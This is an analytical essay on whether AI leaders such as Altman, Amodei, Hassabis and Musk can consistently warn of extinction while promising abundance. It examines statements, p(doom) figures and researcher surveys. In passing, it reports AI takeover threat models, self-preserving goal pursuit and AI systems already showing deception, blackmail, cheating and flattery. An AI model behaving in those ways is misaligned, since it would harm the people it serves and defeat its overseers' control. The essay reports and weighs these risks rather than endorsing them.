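# Can AI leaders consistently warn of catastrophe and promise abundance?

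## The warnings, the promises and what consistency would require

For years, the people who run the leading AI companies have both warned of catastrophe and promised abundance from the technology they are building. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of civilization, up to human extinction. Abundance means that AI makes health, goods and services plentiful for nearly everyone. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI have all made both claims, usually about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, or something close to it. Whether one person can sensibly hold both views also matters outside philosophy, because these four know the systems well and stand to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on what the public believes about them.

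Altman has both warned of catastrophe and promised abundance while running OpenAI. On 30 May 2023 he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a public statement that opens "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Two years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, a post on his personal blog, Altman (2025) wrote that in the 2030s intelligence and energy "are going to become wildly abundant". The post ends, "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence."

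### The 2023 statement

The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. It is one sentence of 22 words, and the part not quoted above places the risk of extinction "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." The organization kept it short deliberately, and explained on its *Statement on AI Risk* page that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that it wanted experts to know how many of their colleagues shared the worry.

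Many AI leaders have warned of catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as the heads of top AI labs who signed, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. The organization verified signatures by email or personal contact. Other signatories include Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI. Two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, also signed. Musk's name does not appear in the press release, so the case that he has also warned of catastrophe depends on his other remarks.

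No leader from Meta had signed the statement when the release went out, which fits what Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has told interviewers. Lovely's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk* records him in 2016 calling the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in April 2024 doubting that anything due in the following year came near an existential risk (extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of a murderous AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Satya Nadella of Microsoft is harder to classify. In February 2023 he agreed that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened. In June, shortly after the statement came out, he told *Wired* that he was not at all worried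 about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast, because it would mean abundance for eight billion people. Technology executives therefore don't all pair warnings of doom with promises of plenty, and several sell AI successfully without mentioning extinction.

Signing the statement commits a person to treating the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, and to very little else. It does not specify a probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign in good conscience, because 1% of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, and so can someone who puts it at 50%. The statement seems to rule out only the views that the chance is negligible and that nobody can lower it. Some leaders have given probabilities elsewhere, for outcomes that they define in quite different ways. The statement also gives no date or account of how AI might kill people, and it does not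 address whether companies should keep building it. The headline on the press release, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", went further by comparing the size of the two dangers. The signatories agreed only to a comparison of how much attention the dangers deserve, and "alongside" does not quite mean that they deserve equal attention.

The 22-word statement also does not mention benefits, so a signatory who later promises a cure for cancer does not contradict it. Any inconsistency would have to come from his other statements or his company's actions.

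### One warning and one promise from each leader

Altman's fullest warning is *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from February 2015, most of a year before the formal founding of OpenAI. Amodei made his main promise in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of some 14,000 words from October 2024, and turned to the dangers fifteen months later in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Hassabis and Musk have mostly talked rather than written. *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) quotes the warning from Musk given below. Musk's promise comes from an on-stage conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and Hassabis's comes from an interview with *Wired*.

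| Leader | A main warning | A main promise |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2015: superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | June 2025: intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and with good governance "we can theoretically have anything else" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026: humanity will soon hold "almost unimaginable power", and it is "deeply unclear" whether its institutions are mature enough to use it | October 2024: 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, "if everything goes right" |
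| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2023: signs the statement on extinction risk | June 2025: an era of "radical abundance", if things go well |
| Elon Musk, xAI | February 2025: AI is "an existential risk, and that's turning out to be true" | November 2023: a "universal high income" in place of a universal basic income |

Altman gave his major warning a decade before his major promise, whereas Amodei published his promise first. Altman has also continued to warn. On 30 November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

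The four warnings also differ in how much they contain. Hassabis's is only a signature, while Altman's 2015 post makes an argument. He wrote that a superhuman machine would not need to hate humans to wipe them out. More probably, it would pursue some other goal and destroy them because they were using resources it needed, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm. He expected survival to be a useful sub-goal of many other goals, and he recalled from his student days in an AI lab that programs often reach their targets in ways nobody predicted. He also wrote that surviving the arrival of such machines "may not be possible" for humanity.

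Altman ranked machine intelligence above dangers he thought more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, because a virus would probably leave some survivors. His phrase "greatest threat" therefore reflects how bad the outcome would be at least as much as how likely it is, and it doesn't give a probability. He also thought machine intelligence was probably still some way off, but he called confidence on this point "sloppy, dangerous thinking".

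Four months later, he combined the warning and the promise in one remark. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, records him telling a conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. He may have been joking, but in the same interview he said that in President Obama's place he would commit something like $100 billion to AI safety research, which suggests that the worry was at least partly serious.

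Amodei's warning is vaguer about mechanism in its opening pages and more carefully qualified. He described a "rite of passage" for the species and wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than it had been in 2023, but added that nothing in the essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". He also reused, almost word for word, the definition of "powerful AI" from *Machines of Loving Grace*. It describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Both essays are therefore about the same technology, so the puzzle can't be resolved by supposing that he fears one kind of AI and looks forward to another.

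### What the promises contain

The promises are mostly about health, wealth and scientific progress. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) reported that in "The Intelligence Age", published in September 2024, Altman foresaw "massive prosperity" and superintelligence within "a few thousand days". VentureBeat highlighted his hopes of fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics. By June 2025 he wrote that the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity, and that AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month. Amodei's list from October 2024 is the most specific. He thought it possible to cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, cure most mental illness, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. On an aggressive timetable, all of this might come 7 to 12 years after he wrote.

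"The singularity" in Altman's title is the supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that life becomes unrecognizable. The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularize the term with a 2005 book that, according to Fortune (2026), predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans with computers around 2045. Altman claimed in 2025 that the process had already started and would feel "impressive but manageable" to people living through it. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he thought the world would be getting richer so quickly that governments could consider policies they could never have afforded before.

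Amodei explains the reasoning behind his promise, which makes it easier to assess. He estimated that breakthroughs in tools and methods, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, happen about once a year and together drive more than half of all progress in biology. Small groups of unusually able people tend to make them, often years after they first became possible. This suggested to him that the constraint is talent, rather than something harder to increase. A country of geniuses could then make such breakthroughs ten times as often, achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. He did not predict a hundredfold increase, because cells take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others.

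The argument about lifespan is weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 over the twentieth century, so Amodei called another doubling "on trend". But he conceded that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing children's deaths from disease, and slowing aging in adults is a different problem. The earlier trend is therefore poor evidence that lifespan will double again. He called the whole list unrigorous and said it would almost certainly prove wrong in its details.

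The conditions attached to these promises matter more for consistency than their size. Amodei's essay is a conditional forecast throughout. He set out to describe a world in which everything goes right, and wrote that the risks were "the only thing standing between us" and a good future. He explained that he had said little about the benefits until then because market forces would deliver many of them anyway, whereas effort could change the risks. He also thought that a company that dwells on the wonders of its own product sounds like a propagandist.

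Altman's sentence about wild abundance in the 2030s is a flat prediction. Many paragraphs later he proposed a "best path forward" whose first step is to solve the alignment problem, that is, to make AI systems pursue what people actually intend. Someone who sees only the famous sentence would not know that the forecast is conditional. In "The Intelligence Age" the condition is even harder to find. Axios observed that Altman did not bother to counter the fear that a superintelligent AI could turn on its makers. Lovely counts disruption to jobs as the only risk he named, which is slightly unfair, since Axios also quotes him on wars over AI if computing power stays scarce. Neither of those risks is loss of control, which was the whole subject of the 2015 post. Someone who read only this essay would not guess that Altman had signed the 2023 statement, though leaving a danger out of one essay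 is not the same as denying it.

### Three kinds of consistency

People who accuse AI leaders of inconsistency often have different complaints, and evidence for one may not support another.

**Consistency of belief** concerns statements made at one time, and whether they can all belong to one set of probabilities. Imagine a surgeon who tells a patient that the operation has an 85% chance of curing him, a 10% chance of killing him and a 5% chance of making no difference. She can spend the morning describing his life after the cure and the afternoon describing how he might die, and she has contradicted herself nowhere. She would do so only if she also told his family that he was certain to recover. If catastrophe and abundance exclude each other, the rule is just that

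P(catastrophe) + P(abundance) + P(neither) = 1,

so a leader who puts catastrophe at 20% can put abundance at 80% and no higher. (They need not exclude each other if "catastrophe" covers disasters that civilization survives, because plenty might follow one.) Conditional promises are easier to square with a warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader thinks there is a 60% chance that people handle the risks, a 95% chance of abundance if they do, and no chance of it if they don't. The overall chance of abundance is then 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%. He can say "if we get this right, it will almost surely be wonderful" and "this could well end in disaster" in the same speech, and mean both. What he can't do is drop the "if" and keep the "almost surely".

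**Consistency of action** means that a person's conduct makes sense given the probabilities and values they state. Suppose a man warns his neighbors that the ice on a pond is thin, then walks out onto it. If he is rescuing a child who has fallen through and nobody else is near, his conduct fits his warning. If he is taking a short cut to the shops, it doesn't, and the neighbors may reasonably wonder whether he believes his own warning. The ice is equally likely to break in both cases, so to judge him they need to know what he was trying to achieve, what else he could have done, and whether he took precautions such as lying flat and bringing a rope. Similarly, the fact that Altman and Amodei run AI companies doesn't by itself settle whether their conduct is consistent with their warnings.

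**Consistency over time** requires that new evidence or argument explain any change in stated belief. Suppose a weather forecaster says on Monday that there is an 80% chance of rain on Saturday, then lowers it to 20% on Wednesday. If a front has moved north in the meantime, she has done nothing wrong. If the only change is that her brother has started selling tickets for an outdoor concert on Saturday, people will suspect repositioning, which means changing the public message to serve an interest, with no matching change of belief. Their suspicion is about her reason for giving the Wednesday forecast, which might still be correct.

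Sorting statements in this way changes which pairs count as evidence. Altman's posts of 2015 and 2025 don't show on their own that he held incompatible beliefs, because he may have changed his mind in the ten years between them. Occasions when a leader made both claims together are better tests of belief. The conference remark of June 2015 is one. Another is Altman's blog post of November 2026, in which he called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also asked for limits (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Amodei made both claims in a single sentence in 2024, when he wrote that most people underestimate both how good and how bad the results of AI could be.

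### The competing readings

There are four main ways to interpret the record. The most charitable is that the leaders hold a single forecast in which very good and very bad outcomes are likely and middling ones are not, and that each speech or essay describes one of the extremes. A harsher interpretation is that the statements contradict each other, because no single set of probabilities and values could produce all of them along with the decision to build. A third is that the leaders changed their minds, so the early warnings and later promises are honest reports from different years, though the leaders may instead have changed only their public position. Finally, the warnings and promises may be reasonably consistent but both wrong, since both depend on the belief that AI will soon be enormously powerful, which a skeptic can reject.

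The same verdict may not fit all four men. Amodei made his predictions conditional, with an "if" in the second paragraph of his most optimistic essay, while Altman's "The Intelligence Age" does not mention the danger of losing control.

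## What the published probabilities of catastrophe measure

Percentages should make it easier to check whether a leader's beliefs are consistent, because a leader who gives one limits how much abundance he can consistently promise. Of the four leaders, Amodei and Musk have given one. People in the field call this figure a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Amodei has given two. Lovely transcribes the first, from a podcast in October 2023, and Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports the second, from a conference in Washington. Between the two, in November 2024, an interviewer asked for his current p(doom) and he declined, saying he had "never liked those words". Pillay reports Musk's figure.

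Altman twice declined to give a probability in the summer of 2026, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) and Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year* (2026). The only entry for Hassabis is his signature on the 2023 statement. Royle's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026) quotes Lila Ibrahim, a colleague of Hassabis who also signed the statement.

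| Leader | Date and venue | Wording | Outcome | Time span and condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023, podcast | "somewhere between 10 to 25%" | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | Neither given |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 17 September 2025, Axios AI+ DC Summit | "25% chance" | Things go "really, really badly" | Neither given |
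| Elon Musk, xAI | February 2025, apparently on Joe Rogan's podcast | 20% chance | Human "annihilation" | Neither given |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 30 July 2026, Capitol Hill | "very low" | AI wipes out humanity | Neither given |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2026, interview with *Fortune* | "Whether it's 10 or eight or six" | Human extinction | End of the decade, according to Prothom Alo; no condition |
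| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2023, the 2023 statement | No number | Extinction | Neither given |
| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | August 2026, interview with *Fortune* | "It's not zero" | Human extinction | Neither given |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 2025, Lex Fridman's podcast | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | "p(doom) scenarios" | Neither given |

Altman appears never to have given a percentage. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists him at ">0%", which almost anyone could accept. He came closest in the conference remark of June 2015, since "most likely" means more than half if he meant it literally. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "Lights out for all of us", but a worst case can have any probability. "Very low" isn't much more informative, because people use it for both one in fifty and one in a million. He told TMZ that anyone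 willing to put an exact number on doomsday must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future.

The numbers Altman mentioned in September were not estimates either. When the interviewer asked about a 10% chance of extinction, he replied that he did not know how anyone could arrive at such a figure, and that companies should not be running a risk of 10%, 8% or 6%.

Ibrahim said that anything more specific than "not zero" would be "just me guessing". She applied the same standard to optimistic predictions. When Royle raised Musk's prediction that money won't matter by 2036, she answered that nobody can really predict what the future looks like.

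### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Journalists often set these numbers side by side. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, puts Musk's p(doom) at 10% to 20% and calls Amodei's "slightly higher at 10% to 25%". The figures don't support the implication that Amodei is more worried than Musk.

Amodei's range from 2023 covers a great deal. He said he was adding together the risk of something going wrong with the model itself, the risk of people, organizations or states misusing it, the risk of AI provoking conflict, and the risk that society simply can't cope. Musk was talking about annihilation. Annihilation would certainly count as a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, but most such catastrophes would leave survivors. So Musk's probability for the outcome Amodei described must be at least 20%, and could be far higher, while Amodei's probability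 of annihilation could be anywhere from almost nothing up to 25%. Musk may well be the gloomier man. (Even his range is uncertain. Axios has him going "as high as 20%", while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at 10% to 30%.)

We can't tell from Amodei's two answers whether he became more pessimistic between 2023 and 2025, because the second is hard to compare with the first. When the Axios interviewer asked for his p(doom), he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which he did not define, and a 75% chance of them going "really, really well". These add up to 100%, so either he was rounding or "really badly" includes every mediocre future as well as the terrible ones.

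An example with invented figures shows how much the definition matters. Suppose a researcher believes the following about the rest of this century:

- a 5% chance that AI kills everyone;
- a 5% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future;
- a 15% chance of a disaster on the scale of civilization, such as an engineered plague that kills a billion people, from which humanity eventually recovers;
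- a 75% chance of none of these.

If a reporter asks her for the probability of extinction, she says 5%. She says 10% for existential risk, which includes permanent loss of control, and 25% for catastrophe. The reporter could write three quite different headlines from these answers, even though her views haven't changed.

The range widens further when estimates cover different time spans or assume different conditions. If she thinks a fifth of the extinction risk falls within the next ten years, her figure for the decade is 1%. Suppose she also thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, and that no weaker AI could kill everyone. Her probability of extinction *if* someone builds it is then 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10%, twice her overall figure.

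Real estimates differ in these ways. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from people who have worked at the leading companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts extinction at about 50% and gives no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thinks there's an even chance of regulation or a coordinated slowdown, his overall figure could be as low as 35%, which is lower than Irving's.

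"Catastrophe" can also mean something much smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports judgments that 272 experts made in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. They thought that 18 of the risks had more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. The examples of a catastrophic outcome were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, an amount of damage that a single bad hurricane can do.

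### What researchers say

Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2023 statement, has put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, according to Royle. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, wrote on X that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, and the post caused widespread alarm.

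Hubinger's estimate is 10% over ten years, while Hinton's range goes up to 20% over thirty years. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, Hubinger's estimate is about 1% a year, which is higher than even the top of Hinton's range, about 0.7% a year.

Some retellings of Hubinger's estimate have made it even more frightening by shortening its time frame. Shendruk quotes his post correctly but then restates it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". A summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade". Coxon had written of "the end of the decade", so people may have merged the two posts. Applying the same 10% to about four years raises the annual risk from roughly 1% to more than 2.5%.

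The largest body of evidence on what ordinary AI researchers think comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, describes the latest survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analyzed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

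The main question covers two outcomes and has no time limit. In the 2023 wording, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, researchers give the probability they put on AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the latest round, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% at least 25%.

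The median has doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%. That doesn't mean much, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can make that jump when a fairly small share of respondents change their answers. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The wording of the question matters about as much as this change over time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that in the 2023 round, the share giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the version of the question.

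Only about a tenth of those invited replied. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers also predate everything AI systems have done since 2024. They are still better evidence about the field than answers from people who have sought out discussions of AI risk. When the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a close variant of the AI Impacts question, the median answer before the event was around 50%.

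People also repeat the AI Impacts result without its definition. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told the Washington State broadcaster TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people go on building it. The survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive but are left powerless, and it did not include the condition that people go on building AI. Forecasters asked only about extinction by a set date have given lower estimates. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and forecasters about extinction from AI by 2100, and the highest median of any group was 4.75%, according to Shendruk.

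Amodei may not be more worried than the typical researcher, since his 10% to 25% covers more outcomes than the AI Impacts question does. Musk probably is more worried, because his 20% is for a narrower outcome than the researchers' 10%.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

A probability can be a betting rate, the price at which someone would take either side of a wager. Ordinary bets on extinction don't work because a pessimist who wins can't collect, but he could take the money first. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% should, ignoring interest, be willing to accept $90 now and repay $100 in ten years if people are still around, since his expected repayment is $90 (0.9 × $100). None of the leaders in the table offered such a bet with his figure.

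More often the number reflects a lot of uncertainty. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes a 10% p(doom) inside a lab as possible shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". Imagine a researcher who thinks there's an 80% chance that alignment is fairly easy, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a 20% chance that it is very hard, with a 46% risk. Her overall figure is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 46%, or 10%. The chance of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten is also 10%, but those odds are known, while a few good experiments could move her estimate to 1% or 46%.

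Sometimes a speaker gives a figure to convey that the danger is too high, and the exact number hardly matters to them. Altman's "Whether it's 10 or eight or six" is an example. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the probability at 10% or more and calls that absurdly high. His estimate may serve the same purpose.

Critics reply that the number still isn't worth quoting. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". AI has never caused an extinction, and nobody has a tested model of how often it would, whereas rain forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of flights. She cites the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of this risk have no special knowledge that makes their hunches better than anyone else's. Averaging many hunches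 doesn't help if they are all baseless. Grace and colleagues themselves warned that experts in a subject often forecast it badly.

There is also some reason to think that 10% has become a figure people repeat. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. The paper attributes this largely to training data, which includes the published polls, and some people who say 10% may also have taken the figure from those polls.

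The objection is right that these estimates are too imprecise to support an argument based on the gap between Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25%. But it applies equally to low estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at below 0.01%, and Altman says "very low", but neither has a record of past extinctions to consult. Anyone deciding whether to build superintelligence has to act on some view of the danger, even if they don't state it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* takes roughly this position, conceding that no objective probability is available but arguing that informed guesses should still affect policy.

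The lack of a track record is harder to answer, because waiting won't supply one. If everyone is alive in 2036, a person who put the risk at 10% will have given that outcome a 90% chance, and a person who said 1% will have given it 99%. Survival would therefore favor the 1% forecast by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. *Bloomberg*, insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes a partial remedy from the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asks experts and practiced forecasters for specific predictions about AI and scores their accuracy over time. It has also asked them about an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity. People who predict near-term developments well deserve somewhat more trust on that question, though their skill may not carry over to an event without precedent.

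## The case that both belong to one forecast with two extreme outcomes

A forecast is two-peaked, or bimodal, when most of its probability lies on very good and very bad outcomes and little on the middle. Someone who holds such a forecast about AI will sound like a doomsayer when asked about the risks and like a salesman when asked about the benefits, without having changed their mind.

Altman gave the best-known example in an on-stage conversation in January 2023, transcribed in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023). An audience member asked for his best and worst cases for AI. In the best case, AI systems might discover more in a year than humanity had in 70,000, probes would explore the whole universe, and there would be "unbelievable abundance". He said the good case was so good that "you sound like a really crazy person" talking about it. He also thought it important to say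 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us".

Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says ...*, dates the event to 12 January and reports that Altman considers the technology's future "a toss-up". That goes beyond his answer, which contained no probabilities. He described two extremes because the questioner asked for them. His answer shows that he took both outcomes seriously, but not that he thought the middle unlikely. Shortly afterwards he predicted that artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as people in all areas, would arrive through "much more of a gradual transition" than people think.

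Amodei has come closer to stating the whole forecast. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that most people underestimate both "just how radical the upside of AI could be" and the risks. He had already estimated the risk in July 2023, when an interviewer asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. He guessed that "things will go really well", with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong (Fortune, 2023). In September 2025, he gave a 25% chance of very bad outcomes and a 75% chance of very good ones, which leaves no probability for anything in between if he meant it literally.

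But the 75% probably isn't Amodei's probability of abundance. In a February 2026 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he said of the world in his optimistic essay, "I don't know how likely it is" (transcript in StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.: 'We Don't Know if the Models Are Conscious'*, 2026). The two answers are compatible if things can go really, really well without going as well as the essay describes. In that case, the 75% includes some futures that most people would place between catastrophe and abundance.

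Amodei also has a personal reason to care about the good outcome. His father died of an illness in 2006, and Fortune (2025) reports that its cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years. He cites this when explaining why he considers himself the optimist despite his warnings. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he expects people to get through the transition only if AI leaders and governments are candid and take the threats more seriously.

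Other leaders' remarks fit the pattern more loosely. In July 2025, after xAI released Grok 4, Musk said AI would "most likely" be good, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the alternative because he would at least like to be alive to see it. Axios sets this remark beside his p(doom) of up to 20%, and the two are broadly consistent. Sundar Pichai of Google said in a single sentence that he was optimistic and that the underlying risk was "pretty high". Hassabis's warning and promise are also consistent, but he has given so little detail that many different forecasts would fit them.

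The idea predates OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepMind. In a 2003 essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could help solve almost any problem, including disease and poverty, but that one with the wrong goals could be a disaster for humanity. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in Cambridge in October 2016 that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which.

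### The arithmetic

Suppose a forecaster scores possible futures from 0 to 100 and believes the following (the figures are invented):

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| An ordinary future | 15% | 50 | 7.5 |
| Abundance | 60% | 95 | 57 |
| Total | 100% | | 64.5 |

Her average of 64.5 would describe a moderately pleasant future, but the only outcome near that score is the one she thinks least likely. Abundance scores 30.5 points higher, and catastrophe 64.5 points lower. A colleague who is certain that the future will score exactly 64.5 has the same average but no reason to warn anyone or promise anything, whereas she has reason to do both. This is a strength of the defence, because it explains why an honest person might talk in extremes, while a defence based only on the rules of probability would show only that she is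 allowed to.

She can truthfully say that AI could end civilization and that abundance is the most likely outcome. She can add that the probability of abundance rises to 80% (0.60 ÷ 0.75) if people avoid catastrophe. But she can't say that AI will probably destroy us. She also can't say that abundance will come, because she thinks there is a 40% chance that it won't.

This forecast therefore doesn't support Altman's flat prediction of 2025 that intelligence and energy will be wildly abundant in the 2030s, if he meant that life will be good for nearly everyone. (There is a loophole. Intelligence could be cheap and plentiful in a world on its way to catastrophe, since cheap intelligence is what makes both extremes possible. Few readers will have taken him that way.)

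The promise depends much more than the warning does on the probability of an ordinary future. If the forecaster moves 30 points from abundance to the ordinary future, her probabilities become 25% for catastrophe, 45% for the ordinary future and 30% for abundance. She can still warn that AI could end civilization, since catastrophe is as likely as before. But abundance is no longer the most likely outcome, its probability if people avoid catastrophe falls from 80% to 40%, and her average drops to 51. So a leader who wants to keep both messages needs a reason to think middling outcomes are unlikely.

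### Why the middle might be thin

The usual argument for a single forecast is that the same capability drives both extremes. A system that can design a cure for cancer can probably also design a pathogen. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the AI "country of geniuses" he hopes will cure diseases would also have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. On this view, more capable AI would change the world more, for better or worse depending on how well it is aligned.

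In the simplest version, alignment works like a switch. If *c* is the probability that AI this powerful arrives, and *a* is the probability that people succeed in aligning it when it does, then

P(catastrophe) = *c*(1 − *a*)

P(abundance) = *ca*

P(ordinary future) = 1 − *c*.

The forecaster's figures follow if *c* is 85% and *a* is about 71%. An ordinary future then happens only if AI turns out to be less powerful than she expected. Amodei allows for that, writing that AI may not advance "anywhere near as fast as I imagine". Someone who thinks AI will be an ordinary technology has a low *c*, which lowers his probabilities for both extreme outcomes.

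Another argument is that the extremes tend to last once reached. An AI system with hostile goals that took control would have little reason to give it back, and extinction is permanent. On the good side, Amodei expects slow experiments and slow institutions to hold AI back at first, but he thinks intelligence "increasingly routes around" such obstacles over time, for instance by finding laboratory methods to replace experiments on live animals. He says the development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable "unless the risks derail everything", which is close to the wording of the switch model.

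### What could fill the middle

Alignment may come in degrees. Amodei lists flattery, laziness, deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviors that AI systems have already shown. All of these are failures of alignment, but a lazy or flattering system is a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. He told Douthat that his intuition about control lies "somewhere in the middle", between people who think AI will follow instructions and people who think it will inevitably seize power. He regards alignment as a complex engineering problem in which developers correct faults one at a time. Such problems usually end in products that mostly work. When Douthat described a world in which millions of AI agents act for people and some of them take down the West Coast power grid, Amodei agreed that things would go wrong, particularly if the industry moved quickly.

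The reply is that a fault that is harmless in a chatbot may be harmful in a system that runs laboratories and armies. At the end of the interview, Amodei also wonders whether the good world and some subtly bad ones might look much alike until quite late, then diverge because of something very small. He offers this as a conjecture, but if he is right, a world of partial failures could be a stage on the way to one of the extremes.

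Alignment isn't the only thing that has to go right. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also worries about terrorists who use AI to cause mass destruction and about a dictator or a company that uses it to take power. Both dangers can arise with AI that does exactly what its users ask. A forecast that depends on several conditions can still have two peaks, though. Suppose rebellious AI, terrorists and would-be dictators each have an independent 9% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is then 1 − 0.91³, or about 25%. The additional dangers do undermine the hope that solving alignment would be enough to secure abundance.

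Slow adoption is a more serious problem for the two-peaked forecast, and much of the evidence for slow adoption comes from Amodei. He thinks a country of geniuses might exist within one or two years, or perhaps five, but that banks and manufacturers will take longer to use it. Missing data and clinical trial laws cause further delays. He cites nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as inventions that worked but had much less effect than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fears.

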